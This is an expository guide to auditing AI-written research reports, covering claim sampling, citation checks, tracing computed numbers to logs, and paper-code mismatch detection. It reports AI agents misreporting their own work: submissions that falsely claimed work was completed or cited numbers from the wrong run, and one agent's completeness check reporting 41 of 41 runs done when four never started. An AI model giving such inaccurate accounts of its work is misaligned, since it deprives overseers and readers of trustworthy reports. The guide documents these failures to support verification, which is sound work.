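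*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes similar maps for a branch of AI research. It warns that chains of reasons can go on forever, so no map is complete. In practice, the auditor stops at claims that nobody would seriously dispute.

A model can draft the map of a report's claims. Wu and colleagues' automatic evaluator draws a graph of each report's claims, conditions and support relations, and requests outside verification only for claims that could affect its judgment. In 69 of 80 pairs of reports, it agreed with people about which report was better. This agreement doesn't show whether it verified the right claims, so someone who knows the subject should still look for missing premises.

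Suppose the search yields 30 of the report's 400 claims: 8 that cite a source, 12 computed numbers, 6 inferences and 4 descriptions of what the system did. The auditor checks all 30, along with any unstated premises, and a sample of the other 370.

### Sampling the other claims

The best reason to sample by type is the Kosmos evaluation described earlier. Scientists confirmed over 80% of the statements from data analysis and from the literature, but only 57.9% of the interpretations. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos fails to distinguish statistically significant results from scientifically valuable ones.

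The scientists could also answer "unsure" at first. If they were unsure because a statement was badly worded, the researchers clarified it and asked again. A reader of the original report would not have had that help, so the percentages may be somewhat too high.

The sample probably contains only 19 interpretations, so the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. A gap this large between interpretations and everything else would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but all the statements come from only three reports. The order is therefore believable, but the 57.9% figure is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

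How many claims to check follows from simple arithmetic, at least if the checker never makes a mistake. Let p be the share of bad claims. A randomly drawn claim is sound with probability 1−p, and n such claims are all sound with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one bad claim is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n

If 5% of a report's claims are unsupported, a random sample of 60 claims has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. If only 1% are unsupported, it takes about 300 checks to reach the same chance.

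The auditor can use the same formula to interpret a sample with no errors. If all n claims turn out to be sound, setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of roughly 3/n. If the error rate were higher than this bound, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%. Sixty sound claims are thus compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, or 20 bad claims in a 400-claim report. If the checker misses errors, this bound is too low, and correcting it requires an estimate of the checker's recall.

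Both formulas assume random draws from a large pool, so the first 60 claims are not a suitable sample. They could also understate the error rate, because Min and colleagues found markedly more errors towards the end of the biographies they checked. Drawing whole pages is risky too, because errors can cluster. Each finding in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs, so one faulty run could introduce errors into several neighbouring claims.

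In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the claims into groups and samples each one separately, so that a small but risky group gets enough checks. A single random sample would not guarantee this. To validate its automatic checker, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* drew 20 verdicts for each of five labels, so that rare labels got as many checks as common ones.

For the invented report, the result might look like this:

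| Type | Claims left | Checked | Bad | Estimated bad among those left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cites a source | 232 | 60 | 3 | 11.6 |
| Computed number | 88 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference | 34 | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| What the system did | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 370 | 150 | 14 | 22.6 |

The auditor checks every inference because inferences are more prone to error, and every description of the system's work because there are only 16. Dividing the 14 errors found by the 150 claims checked would give an error rate of 9.3%, which is too high because inferences make up a larger share of the sample than of the report. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each group's error rate by the number of claims in that group and adds the results, which gives an estimated 22.6 errors in the report's 370 claims, or 6.1%.

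The estimates for the sampled groups are rough. Three bad claims in 60 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 14%. For the computed numbers, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 7.5%, or six bad claims among the 88. The auditor checked almost half of that group, so the real limit is lower, and five or more bad claims would be unlikely. If any number is bad, the auditor should also check the other numbers from the same file, whether or not they were in the sample.

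The 6% error rate is an average over the remaining claims, many of which are simple facts such as the date the subsidy opened, so it is weak evidence about the headline. The headline is an inference, the type of claim that did worst in the Kosmos evaluation. It may be even more likely to be wrong than a typical inference, because a system that searches for striking results tends to pick its largest effects, and some effects are large because of an error.

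The headline also depends on many other claims. If each of the 30 had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Some of those errors would leave the 12% unchanged, and the only way to find out is to check all 30.

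## Checking claims against the sources they cite

In the invented insulation report, 240 of the 400 claims cite a source, which the auditor can check directly. The auditor works fastest by asking questions about each claim in a fixed order, because a bad answer to an early question usually makes the later ones pointless.

| Question | What can go wrong | Verdict to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the source exist? | The system invented the address or the reference | No such source |
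| Can the auditor open it? | A paywall, a dead link or a site that blocks visitors | Not opened |
| Is it the work that the report describes? | The link leads to another paper, edition or year | Wrong work |
| Which passage bears on the claim? | No passage does | Silent |
| Does that passage support the whole claim? | It covers only part of the claim, or conflicts with it | Supported, partly supported or contradicted |
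| Is the source itself reliable? | It is out of date, retracted or written to sell something | A note beside the verdict |

A claim passes only if its verdict is "supported". Claims marked "not opened" are counted separately, because the auditor has learned nothing about them. Any other verdict means the claim is unsupported.

A link in a report may fail because the page has disappeared or because the AI invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a program that requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If there is no copy, the address counts as invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed and 3.5% also had no archived copy. For Google's, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%.

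The archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it also counts as invented. The researchers call their rates lower bounds, but this error pushes the rates up. A live page can also look dead if it blocks automated requests. The researchers used a real browser to open addresses that had refused their program, and 99.7% were live. An auditor should try a failed link by hand, then search for the title, before writing "no such source".

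Two consulting firms' reports show how much this first step can catch. GPTZero said that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report pointed accurately to real sources, and that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources. GPTZero sells detection tools and benefits from such findings, so an independent recount would be worthwhile. Some of the other 40 KPMG citations may point inaccurately to real works. An existence check would have caught the invented sources, and comparing titles, names and dates would have caught most of the rest.

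A working link can still lead to the wrong source, such as the 2019 edition of a statistical bulletin when the claim is about 2024. This is worth checking when links have been repaired automatically, because a model can fix a broken link by substituting any live page on the topic. In one test, three models given a link checker and a chance to revise their answers cut their share of failing links to below 1%, with GPT-5.1 going from 16.0% to 0.6%, but the test measured only whether the links worked.

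Once the right work is open, the auditor should copy the relevant passage and its location next to the claim, so that a second person can repeat the judgment quickly. Software often takes a shortcut and reads only part of the source. Onweller and colleagues' relevance test reads only the first 5,000 characters of a page, which is enough to identify the topic but could miss a figure in an appendix. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested another shortcut in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks. Giving the checker only the passages found by a search, instead of the full source, cut the price by almost three quarters but lowered F1 from 91.6% to 87.3%. Checking the full source is worth the extra money for claims that support a headline finding.

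Assessing a source's reliability takes more judgment than checking whether it supports a claim. A manufacturer's brochure can support a claim about energy savings word for word and still be poor evidence for it. Han and colleagues score reports partly on the reliability and diversity of their references.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that their citations fully support. (It describes the report, unlike a checker's recall.)

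Suppose one page of the invented report makes 10 claims that need a source. Of these, 8 have 12 citations in total, and 2 have none. The auditor finds that 9 of the 12 citations support their claims and that 6 of the 10 claims have full support. Citation precision is 9/12, or 75%, and citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. A system could raise its precision by citing only its safest claims, but its recall would stay low.

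Published studies count supported citations in different ways. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. In the paper's worked example, four of the answer's seven citations are correct, so "citation accuracy" is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid contains ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of these, so "citation thoroughness" is 4/10, or 40%.

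Thoroughness is a strict form of recall. If three pages contain the same fact, citing one is enough for most readers but scores one out of three. The two grids are still useful to an auditor because they can show when a claim cites a source that does not support it but another listed source does. The sixth statement in the same example has this problem, and changing its citation would fix it.

### Sentences that carry no citation

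Writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence, so a checker that looks only at sentences with a link will skip many claims that do have a source. Han and colleagues recover the missing citations by asking a model which earlier sentences each sentence depends on for its meaning. In their notation, C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which s depends. The sources to check are then

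V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations C(k) of every sentence k in R(s)

One example starts with a cited sentence about solar cells that reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different semiconductor materials. It has no citation, so it inherits the previous sentence's source. A sentence in the following paragraph, about solar farms needing less land, inherits the same source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane has no source because it doesn't depend on any cited sentence.

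An inherited citation only tells the checker where to look. If a cited paper on laboratory efficiency contains nothing about land use, the land claim is unsupported, or is better treated as the report's own inference. Han and colleagues reasonably argue that a wrongly inherited citation does little harm, because the checker must still find support in the page. A missed link is more serious, because the claim then looks as if it has no source and their program leaves it out of the source check. In the setting they adopted, the model separated checkable from uncheckable claims with an F1 of 79%, so an auditor who uses this method should read the claims it sets aside.

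### How well deep research systems cite

Published figures for citation quality range from below 40% to above 90%, and much of the spread seems to come from how the researchers counted.

The oldest figures show the highest citation accuracy. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four deep research agents available in early 2025 on 100 research tasks in 22 fields. One of Google's Gemini models paired each statement with its link, merged duplicates and judged whether the linked page supported the statement. Citation accuracy was 90.2% for Perplexity's agent, 83.6% for Grok's, 81.4% for Google's and 78.0% for OpenAI's. The paper's comparison with human ratings covered its scores for report quality but not its citation scores.

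The link study described above gives reason to doubt the 81.4%. It analysed outputs collected for the same benchmark and found that 18.5% of the Google agent's addresses did not work. If both figures described the same citations, nearly every page that opened would have supported its claim, a far better result than any other study has found. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the link study counts addresses and Du and colleagues count statements paired with addresses. Pages may also have disappeared between the two studies, or Du and colleagues' scoring may have left out pages that failed to load.

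Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems, with results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Their results for the deep research modes were:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
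| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

I would not rely on any single cell. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's row is hard to reconcile with the paper's other averages, which imply roughly three or four correct citations per answer but far less than one relevant statement with any support. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators on 100 test cases (a correlation of 0.62). The calculations also exclude the roughly 15% of sources that the software could not read.

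In 2025, Perplexity's deep research mode scored 90.2% in one study and 58.0% in the other. The product may have changed between the studies, but the questions and scoring also differed, so the gap is not enough to conclude that it got worse.

Onweller and colleagues, whose 39–77% support rates were reported earlier, tested newer models on 130 questions, some of them from DeepResearch Bench. They also varied how many tool calls, including searches, a model could make. With a limit of two, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's supported their claims. With a limit of 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Over 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting, so a reader who checked only whether the pages looked right would have missed this drop.

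Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. They may be right, but the drop could also arise because their program judges each citation separately. If more searching leads a model to write sentences that combine facts from three pages, all three citations can fail because each page supports only a third of the sentence, even though together they support all of it. The study does not separate these explanations. An auditor can avoid the problem by first judging a claim against all its citations together, then checking whether each one contributes anything.

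Han and colleagues combine several measures of citation and factual support into an "information integrity" score out of ten. Five deep research systems scored 5.9–7.0, while models without web search scored 1.1–2.3. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower as a deep research system (6.0) than with ordinary web search (6.9). These scores can't be compared directly with the other results because they aren't percentages of supported claims.

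A support rate, such as 80% for one system on one set of questions, gives an auditor a rough idea of how many problems to expect, but the auditor still has to check the report itself to find them.

### When the checker tests only the obvious part

Even when a model is given the right passage, it can accept a claim that the passage does not support. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that models tend to check the most prominent condition in a claim and accept the rest. Ordinary tests can't reveal this because the false claims in them usually contain one conspicuous error, such as a changed number, which a model can catch by checking only the most prominent part.

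The researchers therefore built false claims whose most prominent part was true. They took sound claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, and used a model to change a relationship in each so that a checker could detect the error only by combining several facts. People then removed the ambiguous cases, leaving about 200 false claims of each kind. All eight commercial models tested rejected fewer of these than of the ordinary false claims, for all three kinds of evidence. For charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 92.5% to 87.7%.

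Suppose that the invented report contains this claim, with a link to the evaluation of an earlier pilot scheme:

> In the 2022 pilot, loft insulation cut gas use in detached homes by 9% over two winters.

The evaluation gives a fall of 9% for all homes. Several pages later, it notes that detached homes saved a third less than average. A checker that searches for "loft insulation" and "9%" will find both and pass the claim. The remedy is to list every condition before opening the source, then give each one its own verdict:

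| Condition | What the evaluation contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2022 pilot | The results of that pilot | Supported |
| Loft insulation was the measure | No other measure in the pilot | Supported |
| Gas use in detached homes fell by 9% | 9% for all homes, and a third less for detached ones, so about 6% | Contradicted |
| The period was two winters | Readings from two winters | Supported |

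Checking each part of a claim helps but doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to break each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. The model rejected more of the difficult false claims, but it also rejected more sound ones, and it still did worse on the difficult claims than on ordinary false ones. They tried these instructions on only one model.

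Another of their experiments suggests why. Giving models the relevant individual facts didn't consistently improve their results, but explaining how those facts fitted together did help. So the models were often failing to combine facts they already had, and a longer checklist won't fix that. Where a condition depends on two passages, the checker should write out the step that connects them, as in the third row of the table, so that a person can see whether it is right. The models in the experiment were given these steps, but a checker that has to write its own will sometimes get them wrong.

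### Counting the sample

The earlier sampling example assumed that 3 of 60 cited claims were bad. Suppose that the source check turns out worse:

| Result | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| The source supports the claim | 51 |
| The source does not support the claim | 6 |
| The source does not exist | 1 |
| The auditor cannot open the source | 2 |
| Total | 60 |

Seven of the 60 sampled claims are definitely unsupported, and two more cite sources the auditor could not open. The auditor should try again to get those sources through an archive, a library or an email to the publisher. If that fails, the auditor should report the two claims separately and give the rate of unsupported claims as a range. The rate is 11.7% (7/60) if both sources support their claims and 15% (9/60) if neither does. Across the 232 cited claims from which the sample came, that would be roughly 27 to 35 unsupported claims.

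Some automatic scoring drops sources that fail to load. Here, that would remove the nonexistent source along with the two unopened ones, raising the share of confirmed claims from 51 out of 60 (85%) to 51 out of 57 (89.5%). An invented source should never improve a report's score, so the auditor has to separate it from the inaccessible ones before calculating the score.

It would be just as wrong to assume that sources the auditor could not open were invented. In the link study, the researchers used a real browser to check 600 addresses that their program could not classify, and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. It is less clear whether such pages support the claims that cite them. If the auditor met a paywall, the research system may have met it too and written the claim from an abstract or a search result. I expect more errors among these claims than among those whose sources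 open freely, but none of these studies measured this.

In this sample, the choice matters less than chance, because seven bad claims in 60 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 23%. It matters much more if the 12% headline figure depends on a source the auditor hasn't opened. In that case, the auditor should buy access or ask for another source. Until one of these works, the support for the headline figure remains unchecked.

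### What a source check cannot see

A claim can match its source and still be false, as with the newspaper's misprinted count of homes. Asking whether a source is reliable helps when it has an obvious weakness, but won't reveal an arithmetic mistake by a respectable institution. An auditor would need the original data or an independent source to find the mistake.

A list of references may contain fewer independent sources than it appears to. Suppose the invented report cites four newspapers for the number of homes that took part, and all four copied it from the same ministry press release. Each citation passes the check, but the figure has only one origin. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate how many of an answer's sources are needed to cover its supported statements. This can reveal redundant sources, but not whether they confirmed a fact independently or copied it. For an important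 number, the auditor has to trace the figure in each source back to its origin.

A report can also cite its sources accurately but still choose them selectively. In the same study, GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citation scores of the five, yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions presented only one side. For Copilot, the figure was 94.8%. Many of the questions favored one side (one asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels), and a system that accepts that framing can find real pages to support every sentence. Finding the studies that the report left out takes a separate search for contrary evidence, because checking the cited pages will not reveal them.

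## Tracing reported numbers to the work that produced them

The system itself computed 100 of the numbers in the invented insulation report, so the auditor can't check them by opening cited pages. The auditor has to trace them to the result files and logs that the system's programs wrote while they ran.

The hard part is finding the right entry in those files. A citation leads to one page, but a computed number rarely comes with a file name, and a long run can leave thousands of entries with labels such as `rel_l2_std`. Some teams use experiment trackers, which record the settings, code version and results of every run. These help, but Ding and colleagues point out that trackers don't require anyone to compare the records with the report.

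### A benchmark that kept the files

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested whether AI agents could do research that nobody had yet published. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the follow-up. The instructions required the agent to submit a new paper with its code and logs, and to make sure every number in the paper traced to a log entry. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

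OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times against a list of criteria. To pass the integrity gate, a submission had to meet every integrity criterion, and 21 of the 135 did. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21 itself, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. GPT-6 Astra found that, of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. Many had more than one of these faults.

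The pass rate depends a lot on the rules and the judge. A submission fails if it misses any one criterion, so Claude Opus 5.5 passed on only 4 of its 15 papers even though it met 90% of the integrity criteria. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12 of them, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so bias in GPT-6 Astra's grading probably doesn't explain those agents' lead.

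One of the failures shows why auditors should not rely on a system's own completeness checks. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. Its program for finding missing runs took the list of expected runs from that script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. An auditor should take the list from the plan.

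### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number that contradicts the evidence could be invented, or it could be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong thing. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave the same value for the quantity described in the paper. They labelled another 47 "wrong source" because the value appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run. They found no entry supporting the last 6.

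Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were attributed to the wrong source. The sample overrepresented the kinds of numbers that are easy to trace, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 that belonged to the unmodified baseline. Another presented a standard deviation as an error. In other cases, the result of a single run appeared as the average of several.

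The four-in-five figure for misattributed numbers may include some invented ones, because an invented number also counts as "wrong source" if it equals something else in the files. One paper gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the only match the annotators listed was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. When the researchers added 7 to the last digit of each of 1,351 reported numbers, about 88% of the altered values still matched some entry. An agent that had made up all its unsupported numbers might therefore have produced a similar share of matches. The individual examples are good evidence that misattribution is common, but four in five is better read as an upper limit.

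Searching the files for a reported value is a poor test of whether the number is supported. The search matched 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other. Over both samples, it found a match for 208 of the 211 numbers, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones.

Rounding makes coincidental matches more likely. Any result from 11.5% to 12.5% matches the invented report's headline figure of 12%, and a file with results for a hundred groups of homes would probably contain several. The auditor should first ask for the unrounded value, because a coincidental match with a figure like 12.0374% is much less likely.

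### From a match to a verdict

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the text around a number fits the text around the entry. The program uses no AI model, so it always gives the same result for the same files.

The program collects every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. With each one, it keeps the words in the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It also collects every number in the result files and logs, along with the words in the file's path and the entry's label. The paper's text, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence, because an agent can type a number there without running anything.

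First, the program looks for matches at the reported precision. If the paper gives a value v with d decimal places, an entry u matches when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For percentages it also tries 100 × u, so an entry of 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

Next, it scores the overlap between the two sets of words. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set that belongs to the entry. Then

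s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of shared words, |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets together, and |C| is the number of words in C. Suppose C has 9 words, E has 10, and they share 3. Together they contain 16 distinct words, so s = 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries and calls it S. It ignores entries from bulk data, such as long lists of raw readings, because a summary figure in a paper rarely comes from such an entry.

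A wrong number can still score well if the files hold many similar values under similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving v up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the real number beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or 0.09. If one decoy does as well, p rises to 2/11, or 0.18.

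The program certifies the number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. It labels the number "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data matches. Otherwise it labels the number "unattributed", meaning that the value is in the files but the program can't determine whether it is the right one.

The researchers work through two examples:

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the paper describes | An entropy, in bits | The result of a "raw-sensor encoder" |
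| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` | A setting in a training configuration |
| Score S | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Decoy test | No decoy scores as high, so p = 0.09 | Makes no difference, because S is too low |
| Program's verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

The entry 0.87487 differs from 0.8749 by 0.00003, which is within the allowed 0.00005. A simple search would have accepted both 0.8749 and 0.1000, and 0.1000 has twelve times as many matches. The program got both right, but 0.1000 only narrowly. One more shared word might have raised its score above the threshold, and the result would then have depended on the decoys.

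### What certification is worth

The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84–97%). The researchers had fixed both thresholds before labelling began. On submissions held out for a final test, the result was 27 of 29.

Adding word overlap to the value search raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoy test brought no further gain against the human labels and lowered recall from 60% to 49%. But it cut the share of deliberately altered values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, so it is worth keeping if the auditor suspects that the system invented numbers.

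The 92% may be slightly too high. Both annotators were members of the research team, and when one relabelled 20 numbers, 5 labels changed, all towards "wrong source". Certification also shows only where a number came from, so the program would certify a wrong value if a faulty calculation wrote that same value into the log, the result file and the report.

After correction for the sampling, the program certifies about 23% of a paper's numbers. The annotators found a source for most of the uncertified numbers too, 57% in the final test (again after correction) and 72% in the earlier sample. At these rates, the program would certify 23 of the invented report's 100 computed numbers. If the auditor treated the other 77 as false, between 44 and 55 of those verdicts would be wrong.

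An auditor should treat a failed trace as a reason to check the number, never as a finding that it is false. Knowing why traces fail helps the auditor decide where to look. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify. For 13, the program had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. For 6, neighbouring values in a dense table fitted just as well. For the other 18, a different entry, such as a line in a log, scored higher than the right one.

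A person can trace many of these numbers by reading the sentence, opening the best few matches and finding the line of code that wrote the value. Sometimes the system calculated a figure while writing and never saved it, so no entry exists. If the report gives the inputs, the auditor can redo the arithmetic. Otherwise the right verdict is "not traced", with a list of the files searched.

A low certified share is also weak evidence about a system's honesty. The researchers ran the program on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol and 8–17% from each of the other seven agents. They interpret this as a real difference in traceability because, in the labelled sample, the program found about half of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for the other agents combined.

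That argument doesn't hold up. If the program found only half of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly certify 63% of all Sol's numbers and be right about 90% of the time. The equal rates probably come from the sampling, which took about 40% of the labelled numbers in every submission from certified ones, regardless of their true share. The OpenAI agents may report their numbers more faithfully, or they may just keep files with clearer labels.

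The oddest case is Claude Opus 5.5, which the official judge rated about as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the program certified only 14% of Claude's numbers, although 99% of them appear somewhere in Claude's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at headline figures, since it had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers. An auditor who relies on an AI judge's overall verdict should still check how many numbers the judge traced.

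### A model as the verifier

The researchers also gave the job to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, they gave it the same information as the human annotators: the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the program. All 19 were values from the wrong source, which are the most important errors for a tracing check to catch.

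The model accepted nearly three times as many bad numbers as the program, but it also accepted about twice as many numbers overall. By these figures, about 11% of the numbers the model accepted were bad, compared with 8% for the program. On the 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, the share was 11% for both.

The model's and the program's verdicts differ more in reliability when they are negative. About 34 of the roughly 42 numbers that the model rejected were unsupported, compared with only 46 of the 126 that the program left uncertified. These shares would change in a complete report, because the sample has too high a proportion of certified numbers, but a rejection by the model is clearly the stronger sign that a number is unsupported.

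The program and the model work well together. In the set of 129, both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. For the 12 computed numbers that support the invented headline, the auditor could require both to accept a number and have a person trace the rest. For the other 88, it makes sense to start with the numbers the model rejects. The model can't replace the program's search because it judged only the entries the search had picked out.

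### Recording the source while writing

Tracing numbers is much easier if the system records each number's source as it writes. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Google that does this. In the first draft, the system tags every factual claim with a pointer to a line in a log, an entry in a score file or a reference. A program checks that these sources exist and that the reported score matches the recorded one. Another step checks the finished text against the same sources, since rewording and rounding can introduce new errors.

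The system then strips the tags from the final paper, so an auditor should ask for the tagged version. If the invented report's 12% came with a file name and line number, the auditor could check the label in a minute without guessing among similar entries.

Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers from five systems by rerunning the submitted code and comparing the scores with those reported. All 12 ScientistOne papers that they could test this way passed, compared with only 42% for the worst system. They developed both ScientistOne and the audit, and they compared only each paper's main score, so the result doesn't show that the tags made every number reliable.

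### Checks that need only the report

When the auditor has no files, two older tests from psychology can still show that some numbers are impossible or inconsistent. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check for averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the report gives a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19. For means reported to two decimal places, the test works only with fewer than 100 answers. Brown and Heathers found at least one inconsistent mean in 36 of the 71 articles they could test. The second test, a program called statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistics and degrees of freedom printed beside them. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues used it in *The prevalence of statistical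 reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Of the papers that used significance tests, half had an inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed the conclusion. Neither test can confirm that a number is correct, and neither would help with a 12% fall in metered gas use.

### When the code does something else

A number can come from the right file and still be wrong because the report misdescribes the calculation. The invented report says the analysis left out homes with less than ten months of readings. If the code left out only homes with less than six, the 12% would appear in the result file under the right label but describe a different group of homes. The auditor has to compare the text with the code to find such an error.

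In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how well models find mismatches between published papers and their code. They collected 92 real mismatches, mostly in AI research, from problem reports on GitHub and attempts to reproduce the papers. They added 543 mismatches that GPT-5 had planted in other code. They excluded ordinary bugs. Each of 22 models read a paper with its code and listed the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

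When the models flagged a mismatch, they were usually right. In a closer check of 20 papers, 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were correct, but it found only 41% of the 129 known mismatches. Flags are therefore worth investigating, but their absence is weak evidence that a paper matches its code. The models did worse as the paper and code got longer. They had the most trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper left out, probably because they had no cue in the text to look for it.

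*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness with a group of agents that search in both directions. Some look in the code for what the paper describes, while others look in the paper for each important step in the code. With GPT-5.4, the agents found 80.4% of the real SciCoQA mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, and used only 7% more tokens. Precision was 93.7%, although the scoring ignored flags that were valid but missing from the original list.

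The two studies used different AI judges to decide whether a flag matched a known mismatch, so these figures don't show how far models have improved on the original 46.7%. The comparison between one agent and several is fairer, since both used the same model and judge. The group also did better on 20 recent conference papers, where it found 45 valid mismatches and the single agent found 29, with three false alarms each. Searching from the code needs a filter, because code contains many details that papers don't have to mention, and precision fell to 74.3% without one.

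Even the better system missed about a fifth of the known mismatches. Most of the test papers came from human researchers, and nobody has shown that the system does as well on the code that AI systems write for their own reports. An auditor can still do the two-way search by hand for the results that matter most. In the invented report, that means finding the code for each step of the temperature adjustment described in the methods section, then reading the code for steps missing from that section, such as a line that drops the coldest month.

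## Deriving a result again without seeing the answer

A report can use an unsuitable method and reach a wrong conclusion even when every number traces to the right file and the code does exactly what the report describes. Tracing can't reveal this because it only compares the report with the system's own work. A re-derivation, in which a fresh session works out the result without seeing the report's answer, sometimes can. The answer is hidden because a reviewer who has read "12%" may only ask whether it sounds plausible, instead of calculating the figure.

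### Check questions answered without the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this idea. A language model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them and then revises the draft. In one example, the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

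The researchers varied what the model had in its context when it answered the questions. One version included the draft. Another left out the draft and put all the questions in one new prompt, and a third gave each question its own prompt. The model was Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and it had no search or other tools.

| Task and measure | No check | Draft in view | Draft hidden, questions together | Draft hidden, questions separate |
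| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists from Wikidata, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
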